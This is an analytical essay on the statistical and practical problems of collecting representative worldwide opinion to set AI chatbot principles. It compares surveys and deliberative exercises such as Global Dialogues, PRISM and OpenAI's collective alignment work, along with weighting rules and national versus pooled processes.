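The example assumes that users vote like other adults in their country, which may be wrong. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied users in four countries, recruited from a crowdsourcing platform where people do paid online tasks, so they are not typical of all users. Men made up 77.2% of the Indian participants and 75.7% of the Pakistani ones, while 55.3% of the Brazilians were women. If 77% of a country's users were men, and 70% of men and 50% of women agreed with a statement, support would be 65% among users and about 60% among adults.

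### Predicting one country's votes from another's

An organiser who has only American votes could try to predict another country's votes by post-stratification, using that country's population shares. This works only if the organiser has measured the traits that shape opinion, those traits have the same effect in both countries, and each statement means the same thing in both languages.

Suppose 50% of religious Americans and 80% of other Americans agree with a statement. If 40% of Americans are religious, overall agreement is 68%. Applying the same rates to a country where 80% of people are religious gives a prediction of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%. An organiser who had not asked about religion might still predict 68%. If only 30% of religious people in the second country agree, and 80% of others do, the true figure is 40%, so even the 56% prediction is wrong about whether a majority agrees.

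The traits that the constitution project recorded may not suit a worldwide user base. American regions have no counterpart in Kenya, and an income that is low in Ohio may be high in Nairobi. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study from Meta, reports that a person's country is also a poor substitute for the missing traits. For the study, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country on age, gender, education and region.

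The researchers prepared several answers to each of 60 everyday chatbot requests. For most requests, the answers differed on one of two value dimensions: religious and traditional versus secular, or economic and physical security versus individual self-expression. One answer leaned towards each side and one was balanced. For 20 of the requests, participants chose between these answers and a language model's standard answer. In all five countries, preferences centred near the balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly in each direction. Knowing that someone is Indian or French therefore leaves much of their preference unexplained.

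**The same effect everywhere.** Awad and colleagues' *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) suggests that this condition often fails. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, making about 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Individual traits such as age and gender had only small effects, but countries fell into three broad clusters. People in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Reweighting American answers by age and gender would not have reproduced this difference. The visitors chose to take part, though, so some of the gap between countries may come from differences in who found the website.

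A chatbot's design can also have different effects in different countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested more humanlike chatbots on 1,100 people in ten countries and found that the effects on engagement and trust varied. If Americans vote for a friendly chatbot, it may therefore affect people abroad in ways the voters never considered.

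Translation can change how strong or polite a statement sounds, and Pew Research Center lists comparability across languages and cultures among the challenges of international surveys. Even a perfectly translated statement may be understood differently in different countries. For example, one of the constitution project's seed statements said that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. An American might think of race and an Indian of caste, so equal support in the two countries would not mean that people in both wanted the AI to behave in the same way.

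An organiser can test a translation by randomly giving bilingual people either the original or the translation. About 770 people per version would give a margin of error of five percentage points on the difference between the two. The same people could vote on a whole shortlist. However, bilingual people may understand a translation better than others do.

Using a single language avoids translation but narrows the sample. Participants in the original PRISM study were born in 75 countries but had to be fluent in English. Fluent English speakers have probably had more education and more contact with American culture than most people in their countries.

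Language models are not a good substitute for surveying people either. Durmus and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a test of 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys, and compared a model's answers with those of people in each country. Translating the questions into a country's language did not reliably make the model's answers more like those of its speakers, so asking a chatbot a question in Turkish is a poor way to find out what Turkish people think.

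Even if all three conditions held, American votes would cover only the statements that Americans had seen, and a principle that matters in Senegal may never have occurred to anyone in the American sample. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when language models supply the choices. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from a model contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards security, so people who preferred such an answer could not choose it.

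### OpenAI's surveys

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people judged chatbot answers on sensitive subjects. They lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, and originally came from more than 50. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

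About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. The other 667 or so came from other countries, with an average of 37 from each. Participants could write in their own language but had to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges biased the selection. The survey was also online, so it missed people without internet access as well as those who cannot read English. Average agreement of 80% could hide much lower agreement in countries with few participants.

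In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote and rated criteria for good answers, such as citing evidence or warning about legal risks. The researchers then tested whether these criteria predicted which of two new answers people would prefer, using 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. The predictions were right a little over 60% of the time in both groups, compared with 50% for guessing.

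This is modest evidence that one group's criteria can carry over to another. But the new participants came from 31 countries, and fewer than ten per country is too few to show where the criteria failed. Hitzig and colleagues say that their data cannot support strong claims about how people in general would respond.

### Global Dialogues

In each round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, about 1,000 people use Remesh to answer questions about AI and vote on one another's answers, in sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Prolific, a company that finds people online for paid research, recruits the participants.

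Banks (2025) describes the method in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, on Prolific's website. Prolific divides the places among world regions by population, so if 8.5% of people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample should come from there. It also sets quotas for country and sex where it has many members. Where it has few, anyone in the region can take a place until none are left, so a region can fill its share of the sample even if most of its participants come from one or two countries.

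The dialogues run in seven languages. Translators can check the organisers' questions in advance, but software translates participants' answers during the session. People who are offline cannot take part, and those who speak none of the seven languages well can do so only partially.

Banks calls the sample "genuinely globally representative". Hadfield, who works at the Collective Intelligence Project, and Konya tested how closely it matched the world's population:

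index = 1 − ½ × sum of |sample share − population share|

If 55% of a population is urban but 90% of the sample is, the urban and rural shares each differ by 35 points, and the index is 1 − ½ × 0.70 = 0.65. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives the averages for seven rounds of Global Dialogues.

| Traits compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Country | 0.60 |
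| Country with urban or rural residence | 0.42 |
| Country with gender and age | 0.34 |

The last score is better than it looks, because it covers so many combinations of country, gender and age (2,699) that even a perfectly planned sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79.

There may also be a problem with the calculation. Hadfield and Konya report an average effective sample size of 189 for this comparison, but dividing the average of 1,075 participants by the average loss from weighting, a factor of 3.04, gives about 354. Their formula also drops participants whose combination of traits has no match in the population data, and the gap between 354 and 189 implies that it dropped about half of them, which is surprising because the data cover 237 countries and areas. The index cannot exceed the share of participants who have a match, so if mismatched labels caused the missing matches, the true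 score could be considerably higher than 0.34.

The comparison by urban and rural residence does not seem to have this problem, and it gives an even smaller effective sample of about 96. Hadfield and Konya attribute this to a severe shortage of rural participants. The scores do not show separately whether older people were missing, though an online panel is unlikely to include many older villagers.

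The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. With an effective sample of 96, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the sample cannot show whether a majority of the world agrees.

The project reports more than 10,000 participants in six dialogues in 2025, but Hadfield and Konya's research paper lists 7,522 across seven rounds. The project may have counted participants differently. It plans to add more countries in the global South in 2026 and to survey some of the same people repeatedly.

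### Fourteen people per country

The Collective Intelligence Project says one round had 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country. Even if those 14 were a random sample, the margin of error for an evenly divided question would be 1.96 × √(0.25/14), or about 26 percentage points. If seven of them agreed, true support in that country could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

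Sparse votes make this much worse. If the share of missing votes were the same as in the constitution project, a country with 14 participants would supply about two votes per statement. Participants would also be spread unevenly across countries. If the 1,000 places were allocated in proportion to population, India would have about 180 and Austria one.

The table compares several designs. The margins of error are calculated as if each sample were random and every country had an equal share, so the real errors are probably larger.

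| Exercise | People | Countries | Average per country | Margin per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, one round | About 1,075 | About 59 | 18 | ±23 points |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 | 20 | ±22 points |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | About 1,000 | 19 | 53 | ±14 points |
| Humanlike AI experiment | 1,100 | 10 | 110 | ±9 points |
| Meta's 2023 community forum | 1,545 | 4 | 386 | ±5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | 15,000 | 5 | 3,000 | ±2 points |

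Meta's forum on generative AI, held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, drew participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Like the survey by Zhang and colleagues, it provides some evidence about each country it sampled, but none about the roughly 190 it left out.

Established surveys involve the same choice. The World Values Survey averages about 57,600 people in 40 countries per wave. On the combination of country, gender and age, it scores about 0.20 on Hadfield and Konya's index, below Global Dialogues, because it covers fewer countries. But its effective sample is about 5,700, 30 times as large as that of Global Dialogues.

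Reaching people who are offline requires another method. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* interviewed about 1,000 people per country, mostly by telephone. In some countries, the pollsters dialled random numbers and set quotas for age, gender and education. A telephone survey can include people who have never used the internet, but asking them to judge dozens of statements about chatbots would be difficult.

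Some people can't be reached for political or commercial reasons. The plan for the humanlike AI experiment included a Chinese sample, but nobody in China could access the model being tested. A process limited to current users would also exclude most Chinese people, although AI systems built elsewhere may still affect them.

### One pooled process

The simplest remedy is to put everyone in one conversation and choose the statements with the broadest support. This produces one set of rules and costs the least. It also lets a farmer in Peru and a teacher in Poland discover that they agree, which they might never learn from separate national processes.

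Small countries and some large ones have little influence in a pooled process. Americans would hold about 42 of 1,000 places in a worldwide sample proportional to population. In an earlier example, the software merged a minority camp of about that size into a larger opinion group, which hid the camp's objections.

Summarising the results can also remove minority views. Hitzig and colleagues produced a short version of their data with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted relevant Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version omits both criteria. Participants living in Senegal might have insisted on one or the other, but a pooled sample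 of 1,000 would include about two of them.

Better algorithms can help preserve a range of views, but they cannot supply the views of countries with no participants. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, built a constitution partly from PRISM participants' descriptions of ideal AI behaviour. Their software split each description into separate principles and grouped similar ones by a method designed to keep groups with different values represented. It then favoured principles closest in meaning to the centre of the whole collection, as a rough sign of consensus. This step may discard the unusual views that the grouping had preserved.

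### National processes with a common vote

Organisers could instead run a separate process in each country, where people write and vote on statements in their own language. Translators would then combine the leading statements from every country into one shortlist, and a new sample of people in each country would vote on it.

Parts of this have been done before. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, the United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh, in places including Yemen, Iraq, Haiti and Bolivia. The French organisation Missions Publiques ran an international dialogue on the future of the internet. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies, the organisers translated the background videos into local languages and held meetings in person in some places and online in others. People who took part in person did not need a good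 connection at home.

The main advantage of national processes is that they allow local statements. Someone in Senegal can raise a concern without first persuading an international crowd that it matters, and people elsewhere then see it on the shortlist. Each national process can also use the best recruitment method available in its country.

Recruiting 1,000 participants in each of 70 countries would require 70,000 people, and the common vote would require more. Regional processes may be a sensible compromise. Hadfield and Konya found that Afrobarometer, a survey of about 53,000 people in 39 African countries, matched the countries it covers fairly well (0.53) and had a large effective sample (about 16,000).

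The organiser also needs a rule for combining the countries' votes. Multiplying their agreement rates, as group-aware consensus (GAC) does for opinion groups, does not work with so many countries, because a statement with 95% support in each of 70 countries would score only 0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 0.03. Ranking statements by their lowest support in any country avoids this problem but is very sensitive to sampling error. If true support is 85% in all 70 countries, the lowest measured figure would typically be about 82% with 1,000 voters per country but about 60% with 14, which would wrongly suggest a serious objection in one country.

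Both rules also settle the dispute about target populations by giving every country equal weight regardless of population, so Iceland counts as much as India. In the three-country example above, multiplying the rates produces a tie, because every statement has 90% support in one country and 50% in the other two.

As a compromise, Hadfield and Konya suggest making each country's share of the sample proportional to the square root of its population. The same rule could be used to weight votes. A country with 100 times as many people as another would then have ten times the weight. Like weighting all countries equally, this gives people in different countries unequal weight, and an organiser would have to defend that choice.

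The more basic objection is that countries may be the wrong groups. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within each of their five countries. A secular Indian and a secular American may have more in common with each other than with their religious neighbours. A rule based only on national averages could accept a statement that religious minorities everywhere reject. For example, if a tenth of each country rejects a statement and everyone else supports it, support is 90% in every country. Organisers should also check for opinion groups within countries and across borders.

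In March 2026, Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* set out plans for a citizens' track that would feed into the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. The organisers intended to publish a design by July. Such a track might give national processes a shared place to send their results, but its recruitment and voting rules would determine whom its own results represented.

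### Different principles for different places

A company could also write several sets of rules instead of one. OpenAI says that future work could define several defaults that reflect different perspectives and value systems, and that for some disagreements no single default will satisfy everyone.

How much separate rules for each country help depends on whether people disagree mainly between countries or within them. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 80% of people in one and 30% in the other want a chatbot to follow a certain rule. Adopting the rule everywhere satisfies 55% of people. Adopting it only in the first country satisfies 80% there and 70% in the second, or 75% overall. But if support is 55% in one country and 45% in the other, separate rules raise the overall share only from 50% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within countries, which suggests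 that many value questions are closer to the second case. On those questions, letting individuals choose would satisfy more people than national rules.

The case for local rules is stronger when the relevant facts differ from place to place. The Collective Intelligence Project tested chatbots on practical questions before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections and found that most gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context. A principle about election information needs local detail to be useful, and people in Sri Lanka are best placed to say what it should contain.

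National rules can also harm minorities, since a majority could vote to have the chatbot treat an unpopular religion or sexual orientation as shameful. A government might press a company to adopt such a rule and call it the public's choice. A common minimum set of protections would limit this harm, but choosing them would again require a process across countries. In practice, migrants, travellers and people who share a language across several countries also do not fit neatly under one country's rules.

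Letting each user choose the chatbot's rules avoids imposing a national majority's view, but it cannot settle questions that affect other people. In one of Hitzig and colleagues' prompts, an imaginary manager wanted a legal way to avoid hiring women as leaders. On average, participants did not want the chatbot to help, even within the law. With individual settings, the manager would let the chatbot help, and the women who applied would have no say, wherever they lived.
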